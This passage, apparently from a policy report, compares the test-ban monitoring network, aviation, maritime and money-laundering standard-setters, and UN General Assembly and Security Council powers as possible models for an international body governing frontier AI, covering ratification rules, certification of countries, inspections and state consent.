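| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 15% |
| Infrasound | Very low sound waves in the air | 60 | 2% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 27% |

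By November 2025, 307 of the 337 monitoring facilities had been certified, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where analysts combine them to work out where and when an event occurred and whether it looks like an explosion or an earthquake. All 188 signatories can see the data. The treaty leaves it to states, rather than the centre, to judge whether anyone has carried out a nuclear test.

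The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017, as the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* notes. North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no stations, but shock waves cross borders, so stations in other countries recorded the tests without its consent. The network's designers aimed to detect an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, but Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that it can now detect 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

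AI training produces no signal like that of a nuclear test, and counting chips does not show what they are computing. A preparatory commission for AI could start early on a register of chips and test inspection methods. But it would learn much less about the states that stayed out than the CTBTO learned about North Korea.

### What it cannot do before entry into force

The treaty bans explosions of any size, but Floyd says the network will never be able to detect those close to zero. A state could also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives in the autumn of 2026 to learn how to recognise such a test. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from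 a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, describes all the signatories as compliant, which may be true, but the network cannot prove it.

On-site inspection could settle some of these doubts. If the treaty were in force and both countries had joined, the United States could ask for an inspection in China as follows:

1. It sends a request to the Executive Council, based on the network's data, on its own technical intelligence such as satellite images, or on both.
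2. China has up to 72 hours to explain.
3. The Council decides within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour.
4. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They can stay for 60 days, and the Council can allow 70 more. Drilling for samples needs another vote.

According to ACRONYM, the United States wanted inspections to need a simple majority, while China wanted two-thirds so that America and its allies could not approve one by themselves. They settled on 30 of the Executive Council's 51 votes, so 22 members could prevent an inspection by abstaining. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Council vote to stop it.

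There is not yet a Council to ask for an inspection, so nobody can send inspectors to China. The United States has contributed to this by not ratifying the treaty. For now, the commission can only practise inspections. In October and November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a six-week mock inspection in Namibia, following earlier exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. The CTBTO (2025) itself says that final confirmation of a test must come from what inspectors find on the ground.

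No one can formally find a state in breach, suspend its rights or recommend joint measures against it, because those powers belong to the Council and the conference of parties, which do not exist yet. States are refraining from tests by choice, and each can reverse that decision.

### The arithmetic of the clause

Requiring every state on a long list is riskier than it looks. Suppose that each of the 44 ratifies with probability *p*, and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them ratify is *p* multiplied by itself 44 times:

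P(all 44 ratify) = *p*⁴⁴

If each state is 95 percent likely to ratify, the treaty has only about a 10 percent chance of success. For an even chance, each state would have to be more than 98 percent likely to ratify.

If any 35 of the 44 states were enough to bring the treaty into force, it would fail only if ten or more stayed out. With *p* at 0.95, the expected number staying out is about two, so ten would be very unlikely.

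| Chance that each state ratifies | All 44 ratify | At least 35 ratify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.00005 | 0.62 |

Thirty-five have ratified, which is enough for the treaty to be in force today under this rule. But Britain and France would be the only nuclear powers in it. Inspectors could go to Belgium, but not to China or the United States.

Real states do not decide independently, though. Russia withdrew its ratification because the United States had not ratified. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would not sign until its regional situation, mostly meaning India, allowed it to. Floyd expects a "domino effect" if one major power tests again.

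Links of this kind can make the chance of full ratification much higher than the formula gives. Suppose that 35 states are certain to ratify and each of the other nine has a 0.6 chance. If the nine decide independently, the chance that all of them ratify is 0.6⁹, or about 0.01. If eight of them copy the ninth, the chance is 0.6. The links also make it more likely that all nine stay out, which is closer to what has happened.

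The clause also affects how likely each state is to ratify. India might have stayed out under any rule, but it was willing to stand aside until the attempt to make it join led it to veto the text. A state whose ratification is required can also hold out for concessions, which it could not do if the others could start without it.

### The trade-off for AI

An AI agreement could require ratification by both the United States and China before it takes effect. A state that limited its own training runs while its main rival did not might never catch up. This clause would protect each state from that risk, because neither would be bound until both were. However, either state could prevent the agreement from taking effect by not ratifying it.

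Naming only those two would at least avoid a mistake made by the test ban negotiators, who hid the eight states that worried them in a list of 44 and so also gave vetoes to Egypt, Iran and North Korea. A list of just the eight would have failed as well, because six of their ratifications are still missing. The 44 were states with reactors in the mid-1990s. A list of the leading AI developers might be out of date within a few years, with no way to correct it before entry into force.

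A right to withdraw offers some of the same protection without a veto. The test ban treaty has a withdrawal clause much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, so a nuclear power that ratified early and then saw a rival test a weapon could have withdrawn. But it would have had to wait six months, which is a long time in AI. A treaty that let states leave much faster might collapse at the first accusation of cheating.

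The negotiators also had a chance to put a time limit on the veto. In June 1996 Ramaker proposed a strict list of states whose ratification would be required for the first five years. After that, 75 ratifications would have been enough, although any state that had ratified could have called a conference, which would have needed a two-thirds vote to go ahead. States that disagreed could have put off joining until the original conditions were met. Britain and Russia rejected the proposal immediately, but ACRONYM thought it might have succeeded if it had come earlier and used a different list. The treaty has 179 ratifications, so under this proposal it would almost certainly be in force by now. An AI agreement would need a time limit much shorter than five years, and its members would still have to decide whether it was worth starting without the United States or China.

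## Aviation and money-laundering standards, and the AI certification proposal

The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies send inspectors into countries under agreements those countries have accepted. The international bodies that set standards for airlines, ships and banks have much weaker powers, and cannot fine a state, ground an aircraft or close a bank. Most governments follow their standards anyway, because other governments and companies may refuse to do business with those that don't. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed governing AI in the same way.

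### Aviation standards

In September 1944 President Roosevelt invited governments to a conference on civil aviation. Fifty-two took part and signed the Chicago Convention that December. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 members.

Under Article 37 of the convention, member states promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO writes the common standards. Article 54 gives this job to the Council, a body of 36 states that the full Assembly elects every three years. Under Article 90, a standard needs 24 votes, two-thirds of the Council. It takes effect about three months after the Council sends it to the member states, unless a majority of them register disapproval.

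A state that finds a standard impracticable can keep its own rule, but Article 38 requires it to tell ICAO how the rule differs. If the Council has amended an existing standard, the state has 60 days to do this. ICAO then informs the other members. States therefore accept new standards by default but can refuse any of them by giving notice.

This is much faster than amending the convention itself, which requires ratifications. In 1990 the Assembly approved an amendment to enlarge the Council from 33 seats to 36, but ten years later it still had not taken effect, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

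If a state refuses an ICAO standard and applies a lower one, its airlines may be unable to land abroad. Article 33 obliges members to recognise one another's pilot licences and aircraft certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited its members to check whether they meet the standards. The auditors examine the government's oversight, not the airlines. They check, for example, whether the regulator has enough legal power and enough qualified inspectors. ICAO publishes the results, and the state draws up a plan to correct the faults. If auditors think a state cannot properly oversee its airlines or airports, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern".

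ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015, after its auditors found that the Thai regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Other governments decided for themselves how to respond to ICAO's evidence and for how long. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration, which makes its own assessments of other countries, barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and made its airlines apply for their certificates again. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the American restriction lasted until April 2025.

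*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites aviation's safety record as evidence that this approach works. It reports 41 accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers in 2019. Better engines and navigation must explain much of the improvement, but ICAO's standards probably helped spread them.

### Tacit acceptance at the maritime organisation

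The International Maritime Organization (IMO) in London sets rules for ships and has 176 members. In the 1960s an amendment to its main safety treaty took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had expressly accepted it. Governments were slow to do the paperwork, and none of the amendments that the IMO adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever entered into force. Its later treaties therefore use tacit acceptance for technical rules. Under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, it works like this:

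1. A state proposes an amendment to one of the treaty's technical annexes. The IMO circulates it at least six months before the Marine Environment Protection Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts the amendment if two-thirds of the parties present and voting support it.
3. The committee sets a deadline for objections, at least ten months later.
4. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
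5. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the deadline, for every party that has not rejected it.

A state that does not object to a rule is bound by it. Objecting gives a state only limited relief, because MARPOL requires parties not to treat ships from states that have not accepted a rule more favourably than their own. A port in a state that accepted the rule can therefore apply it to the objector's ships. Ports can also detain ships that break IMO rules, and the IMO audits governments much as ICAO does.

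The procedure still works well for ordinary business. In spring 2026 the committee adopted limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, which will enter into force on 1 September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). The sixteen months between adoption and entry into force is the shortest period the procedure allows. At the same meeting, the committee failed to adopt much more ambitious rules on carbon emissions.

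### The carbon rules

The carbon rules, the Net-Zero Framework, would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions. Each ship would have to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, measured against two sets of annual targets, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund whose uses would include helping developing countries clean up their shipping.

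In April 2025 the committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, which allowed it to proceed to adoption. The United States had left the talks, and by October it was threatening supporters of the rules with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. When the committee met to adopt the rules, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

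The opponents therefore never had to use the objection procedure. Blocking the amendment that way would have been hard, because it required objections from a third of the parties or from parties with half of the world's tonnage, and the United States has a small merchant fleet. An objection by the United States alone would not have protected its ships in foreign ports. Stopping the amendment before adoption was much easier, since tacit acceptance only begins once two-thirds have voted yes.

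Despite the delay, observers thought after talks in September 2026 that at least two-thirds of states favoured central pricing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). If they were right, a vote might have narrowly succeeded, though governments that support an idea in a working group may abstain when a large trading partner threatens them. PortNews's *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that another five days of talks in November failed.

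Some delegations had also begun to argue that MARPOL's annex on air pollution does not cover mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The argument resembles the International Court of Justice's reasoning about the World Health Organization in 1996. States that agreed in advance to let a committee revise technical rules can say they never agreed to let it raise money.

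The committee ended its next meeting on 4 December 2026 without a vote. It approved an outline that would replace the two sets of targets with a single set, which would split into two at an unspecified date, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Shipping companies could also invest in clean projects, and earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. Governments will discuss the outline in April 2027. The measures could not start before 2029, and even the outline may not have enough support to pass. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay and says most countries backed the original design.

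An AI agency that used tacit acceptance to lower its training threshold would need shorter deadlines, because six months of notice plus sixteen months of waiting is almost two years. But a lower threshold that seriously hurt a leading state's companies would be more like the carbon rules than the North-East Atlantic limits. A government that expected to lose from it would pressure the other members before the vote.

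### A standard-setter without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris has no founding treaty. The G7 countries set it up in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries, to fight money laundering. It now has about 40 members. Under its 40 Recommendations, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The Recommendations are not legally binding, yet about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies linked to FATF.

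FATF and these regional bodies check one another's members through mutual evaluation. Officials from several other countries study the laws of the country under review, then visit it for about two weeks to interview regulators, police and banks. They give separate marks for whether the law meets each of the 40 Recommendations and for whether the system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money. Members discuss the draft report at a full meeting, and FATF publishes the final version.

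A country with poor marks normally has a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF can put it on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to correct their faults, and FATF monitors their progress. The black list is for countries that do not cooperate, such as North Korea, and FATF asks all governments to protect their banks against these countries.

The grey list carries no formal penalty. But a bank that handles payments from a listed country must make more checks and risks trouble with its own regulator, so it may decide the business is not worth keeping. The FATF system therefore depends on private banks, which only want to protect themselves.

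This pressure also works on countries that never joined. Pakistan is in FATF's Asian regional body but not in FATF itself, and it had no vote on FATF's decisions to grey-list it in 2018 and to remove it from the list in October 2022. After the listing, Pakistan passed a series of new laws and prosecuted leaders of militant groups. It worked through 34 required actions before FATF removed it.

Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own figures, which show that 76 percent of countries complied with the Recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. A government can pass the required laws and then enforce them badly, which is why FATF introduced the second set of marks.

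### What a listing costs

Researchers have disagreed about whether grey-listing does much harm. Countries are listed because their financial systems have problems, which may drive money away even without a listing. Banks can also read the evaluation report months before the listing and leave early, which makes the listing's effect look smaller.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, tried to isolate the effect of the formal announcement. It combined data on bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading and used two methods. The first compared the money flowing into and out of a country around its listing date with the flows a statistical model predicted had the country not been listed. A machine-learning procedure chose which economic and financial conditions the model included. The second measured any sudden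 jump within a short period before and after publication.

With the first method, inflows fell by between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $400 billion a year would lose $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion each quarter. The second method gave a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when a country was listed. Outflows changed less, and less consistently. When FATF took a country off the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back, probably because banks are slow to reopen account relationships they have closed.

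The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. The first could miss some other cause of the decline, and the second assumes that nothing else important happened to the listed countries at the same time. Earlier results point in the same direction but are less consistent. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund study, also used machine learning and found a large fall in inflows. Collin and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments through the SWIFT banking network. But two older studies, one of 38 tax havens and one of 126 countries, found little or no consistent effect.

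Inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. A listing therefore hurts countries that depend on foreign banks the most. The study measures the cost of being listed but does not test whether listed countries then did more to stop money laundering.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying this method to frontier AI through an International AI Organization, which would certify that countries, rather than companies, meet minimum regulatory standards. Participating states would then pass laws against importing goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries, much as parties to the chemical weapons treaty limit sales of certain chemicals to non-parties.

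A country seeking certification might have to license any training run above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, any company that carries out such runs, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a data centre with 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The paper says the training threshold would have to change over time. It already looks low, because GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months before the paper appeared, probably took about twenty times as much computation.

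National regulators would inspect the companies, and the organisation would check that the regulators were doing their job. The main advantage is secrecy, because American officials would examine American developers and no foreign inspector would need to see a model or the methods behind it. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead.

An imaginary country, Delvia, has one AI developer, two large data centres and a company that sells diagnostic software to foreign hospitals. It took no part in writing the standards. Once the United States, the European Union and Japan adopt the import rules, their hospitals can no longer buy the company's software, because the developer trained the underlying model in Delvia. Foreign suppliers also stop shipping chips for a third data centre.

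Delvia's parliament passes a licensing law. The government has few AI specialists, so it asks the organisation to monitor the developer but keeps the power to impose fines. Auditors then visit, read the law, compare the data centres' records with the chip makers' sales records, and ask what the regulator did the last time a company broke the terms of its licence. If they are satisfied, Delvia gets its certificate. The hospitals can buy the software again, and Delvia can apply for chips, although suppliers may still refuse for other reasons.

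Suppose the developer later trains a large model without a licence, and the government does nothing because an election is near. The organisation can withdraw Delvia's certificate, which forces the hospitals to find another supplier, but it cannot fine the developer or stop the training run.

In a stronger version of the plan, Delvia would also have to adopt the import and export limits in its own law to get its certificate. States normally hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but here punishment would be automatic unless states acted together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to start and could unravel if one large market left.

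The AI certification proposal called for governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but it did not start such a process.

### Will exclusion work for AI?

The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes any system built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The paper gives sensible reasons for this: private companies build most frontier models, and arms control is slow and often fails. But the same model can be used by a hospital and an army. A government that wanted to avoid the rules could put its most dangerous training run under its defence ministry, where auditors would have no right to inspect it. National laws already have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that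 exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents.

Exclusion also depends on identifying what to exclude. Airport staff know which country registered an aircraft, and a bank knows where a payment came from, but a customs officer cannot tell whether a car's designers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The limits on chips would be easier to enforce.

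Large states can withstand exclusion much better than small ones. In 2022, after Western sanctions, Russia kept hundreds of aircraft its airlines had leased from foreign companies and put them on its own register. ICAO declared a safety concern and the United States downgraded Russia's safety rating, but Russian airlines kept flying at home and to friendly countries. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but its members did not agree to Ukraine's requests in 2023 and 2024 to blacklist Russia. China has a huge home market and is building its own chip industry, so it could probably do without AI certification for a long time.

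The United States would be an even harder case. If it failed an audit, other members would have to give up American models, which include many of the most capable, and would suffer at least as much as American companies. The carbon talks also showed that a large market can use the same pressure to stop rules it dislikes. Trager and colleagues partly recognise the problem, noting that the great powers share an interest in safe aviation but have divergent interests in AI. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced states, as the nuclear agency does. This might persuade those states to join but would also make it difficult to fail them in an audit.

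The import limits might break trade law, since members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate against one another's goods. The paper argues that the limits would probably be lawful, because WTO rules allow measures that are necessary to protect life or national security and treat international standards as a good basis for them. This is plausible, but a small club would have trouble showing that its standards are international. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges refused to accept a group's standard as international because new members could join only by invitation. An AI organisation open to every country would be in a stronger position. The law might matter less than politics in practice, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new appeal judges and the appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.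 A state that loses can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

Pressure on outsiders also raises the question of whether they really consent. Delvia could legally refuse certification, and the Vienna Convention does not forbid such trade pressure. But if Delvia refused, it would lose its export market and its supply of chips. If it agreed, it would be accepting rules that other countries wrote and could change without its vote. Supporters can reply that states join many treaties because they would lose too much by staying out, and that Delvia's neighbours have a right to protect themselves from badly regulated AI.

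The reply is reasonable, but countries that consent under pressure may comply poorly. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that grey-listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance while damaging their economies. An AI regulator that existed mainly to satisfy auditors would be unlikely to stop a powerful local company. Giving countries like Delvia a vote on the standards would reduce the leading states' control, but their governments would have less reason to fake compliance with rules they helped to write.

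## Bodies created by United Nations resolution

Almost every state already belongs to the United Nations, so the UN might be able to create an AI body by a vote, without a new treaty. In 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, created two modest ones, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance. It later appointed the panel's members over American objections. Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can give a body authority over states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the resolution.

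### The advisory report of 2024

In 2023 the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked a group of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to advise on governing AI. Their task included considering what a new international agency might do, what form it might take and when it might start. In their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they decided not to recommend an agency for the time being. They thought nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and they saw little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. Their proposals included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a small AI office within the UN's staff.

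The advisers also described developments that might justify an agency later, such as the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". An agency might then set safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents and verify that states were keeping their promises. The advisers left the decision to governments and did not suggest who should judge whether any of these developments had occurred.

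In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). His warning is close to the advisers' first example, but a company's warning does not oblige any government to act.

The advisers admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, so they proposed that a panel of experts watch for one. However, the chemical weapons organisation needed four years of preparation even after states had signed its treaty, so the panel could foresee a danger and there could still be no agency to deal with it.

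### The panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets the panel's membership at 40 experts, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They publish one main report a year, which summarises existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and others for up to two days a year. The Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies' work.

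In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and said her country would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). America's European allies voted in favour, and two Americans sit on the panel.

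The United States could not stop the appointments because no state has a veto in the Assembly. The country also lost very little, since the panel cannot require governments or companies to do anything. The dispute may still hurt the panel, because most of the companies whose evidence it needs are American.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe the report as an urgent call for guardrails, with evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Guterres announced several initiatives there, including a pledge on child safety and the global fund that his advisers had recommended. Hickok and her colleagues see growing agreement among states, but they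 work for a campaign group that had proposed such a panel, and later events suggest that the agreement is weak.

Governments set up the panel and the Dialogue without a vote. Fifteen months later, in November 2026, a committee of the Assembly voted on a Russian draft resolution supporting both bodies. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). TASS, which counted 42 abstentions, reported that Brazil, China and India voted in favour and that the full Assembly was due to decide in December. Many of the 57 did not oppose the panel itself. The EU objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN review before states had discussed its substance, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly about procedure.

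### What an Assembly vote cannot do

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can decide the UN's budget and create bodies to help with its own work. On most other matters it can only make recommendations to states. An AI body created by an Assembly vote alone would therefore lack powers that an inspectorate needs.

A body created by a General Assembly resolution could not bind anyone. If 150 states voted to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer in any country could lawfully start one the next day unless national law forbade it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes resolutions the Assembly adopted even though both the United States and Russia voted against them. Neither country has to follow those resolutions.

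It also could not send inspectors into a country that refused them. In December 2016, after Russia had repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria, the Assembly voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a team to collect evidence of crimes in the Syrian war. The team gathered a great deal of evidence from refugees, other governments and campaign groups, but could not work inside Syria while Bashar al-Assad ruled it. A similar team for AI could study satellite images of data centres and any chip sales records that governments chose to share. These would help it find large sites, but not learn what the chips were computing.

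The third problem is money, because the Assembly can fund a small body from members' mandatory dues but cannot bill states for an organisation whose treaty they have not joined. Even UN dues are hard to collect. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its Assembly vote once it owes two full years of contributions. The Soviet Union reached that point in 1964 by refusing to pay for peacekeeping, and the Assembly went almost a whole session without voting rather than apply the rule. Unpaid dues to the regular budget reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). The resolution that created the AI panel provided no new money, and the panel relies on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions.

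A body created by the Assembly can still be a first step towards a treaty. The UN Industrial Development Organization began as an Assembly body in 1966 and became a separate organisation in 1985, after enough states had ratified its constitution. In November 2026 Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). If that oversight includes inspections, states will have to consent to them unless the Security Council orders them.

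### How the Security Council can bind states

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. If the Council wanted to act against a dangerous AI project, it could proceed as follows:

1. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it decides that the project is a threat to the peace.
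2. Under Article 40, it can call for temporary measures, such as a pause in training, while it considers what else to do.
3. Under Article 41, it can order measures that do not involve armed force, such as stopping trade in chips.
4. Under Article 25, all UN members must carry out its decisions, including members that opposed them.

The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat. In 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It can also choose which measures to take, because Article 41 only lists examples. In 1993 the Council created a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, although Article 41 does not mention courts, and the court's appeal judges upheld its creation two years later. By the same reasoning, the Council could probably create an AI inspectorate.

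Politics is a much greater obstacle than law. Under Article 27, a decision of this kind needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. A party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. The United States or China could therefore veto an order to inspect its own data centres or those of an ally.

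A Council order can bind a state against its will, but only because the state accepted Article 25 when it joined the UN. That consent was not entirely free. When smaller states objected to the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, the great powers made clear there would be no UN without it. An American senator, Tom Connally, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to make the point. States were also consenting to a general procedure, decades before anyone could have had AI in mind. They cannot now remove the veto by outvoting the great powers, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

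The Council has held several meetings on AI since 2023 without using these powers. Latvia's ambassador, the Council's president in November 2026, said the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and saw this as the Assembly's job, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Latvia and Greece have set up an informal group of experts to advise the Council on emerging threats.

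### The inspectors in Iraq

The Council has created an inspectorate before. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, resolution 687 set the terms of a ceasefire with Iraq. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 km. A new UN Special Commission would supervise this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would deal with the nuclear programme.

The Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance. Iraq accepted within days but complained that it had no choice. Iraq had just lost a war, and sanctions had stopped most of its oil exports. The Vienna Convention's rule against treaties obtained by force did not help Iraq, because the Council had authorised the war.

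Inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, but Iraqi officials hid documents and blocked access to some sites. In September 1991 they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back papers about the nuclear programme. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Even so, the inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and missiles. After the American-led invasion of 2003, search teams found no remaining stockpiles, so inspections and sanctions had worked much better than the invading governments claimed.

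Most of the Special Commission's inspectors were on loan from governments. The Commission left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the Commission to listen to Iraqi communications. The Commission's successor hired inspectors as UN employees to make them more independent. An AI inspectorate would also have trouble finding independent inspectors, because most people who understand frontier models work for the leading companies or for governments that compete with one another.

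The Security Council imposed weapons inspections on Iraq after the country's military defeat, with the support of all five permanent members. China, France and Russia turned against strict enforcement only later in the 1990s. No leading AI state is in a position like Iraq's, and the two strongest can veto such a resolution.

### Ordering every state to pass laws

In April 2004 the Council used its powers more broadly. A Pakistani scientist, A. Q. Khan, had recently admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad, and governments feared that terrorists might buy it. Resolution 1540 ordered every state to ban terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States also had to secure related materials and control their export. The order did not concern a particular country or crisis and had no end date, so it looked like legislation. Pakistan, then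 a member of the Council, questioned the Council's right to legislate for the world but voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously.

Each state writes and enforces its own laws under resolution 1540. A Security Council committee collects reports and helps states that ask, but it cannot inspect or punish anyone. Nearly all states have sent at least one report, although many still lack some of the required laws.

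A similar resolution on AI is easier to imagine than an inspectorate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the Council for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw helping terrorist groups build biological weapons, which should cover help that involves AI. The Council could also order every state to require the tests and incident reports from its developers. The permanent members might accept such an order because each would supervise its own companies, but for the same reason it would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

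### The case against requiring consent

Some legal scholars think international law gives each state too much power to refuse. Andrew Guzman's *Against Consent* (2012) makes this argument most directly. The argument can be applied to AI in four steps.

The argument starts from some harms crossing borders. If a developer in one country loses control of a dangerous model, people in other countries may suffer, and their governments cannot prevent that harm by regulating domestic companies.

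A state normally consents only to rules that leave it no worse off. Suppose a limit on training would be worth 5 units of safety to each of ten states, but would cost one of them, Arden, which has the largest data centres, 25 units in lost business. Arden would lose 20 overall and would refuse, even though the other nine would gain 45 in total and the world would be better off by 25. Where negotiators need consensus, one such state can block the text for everyone. Guterres had asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The main talks on these weapons work by consensus and had not produced one by then.

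In theory the nine could pay Arden to join. Any payment between 20 and 45 would leave everyone better off. But Arden has no reason to accept 20 if it thinks the others would pay 44. Each of the nine would also like the rest to pay, and a country that would have joined for nothing might claim it needs compensation too. The bargaining could easily fail even though a deal would benefit everyone.

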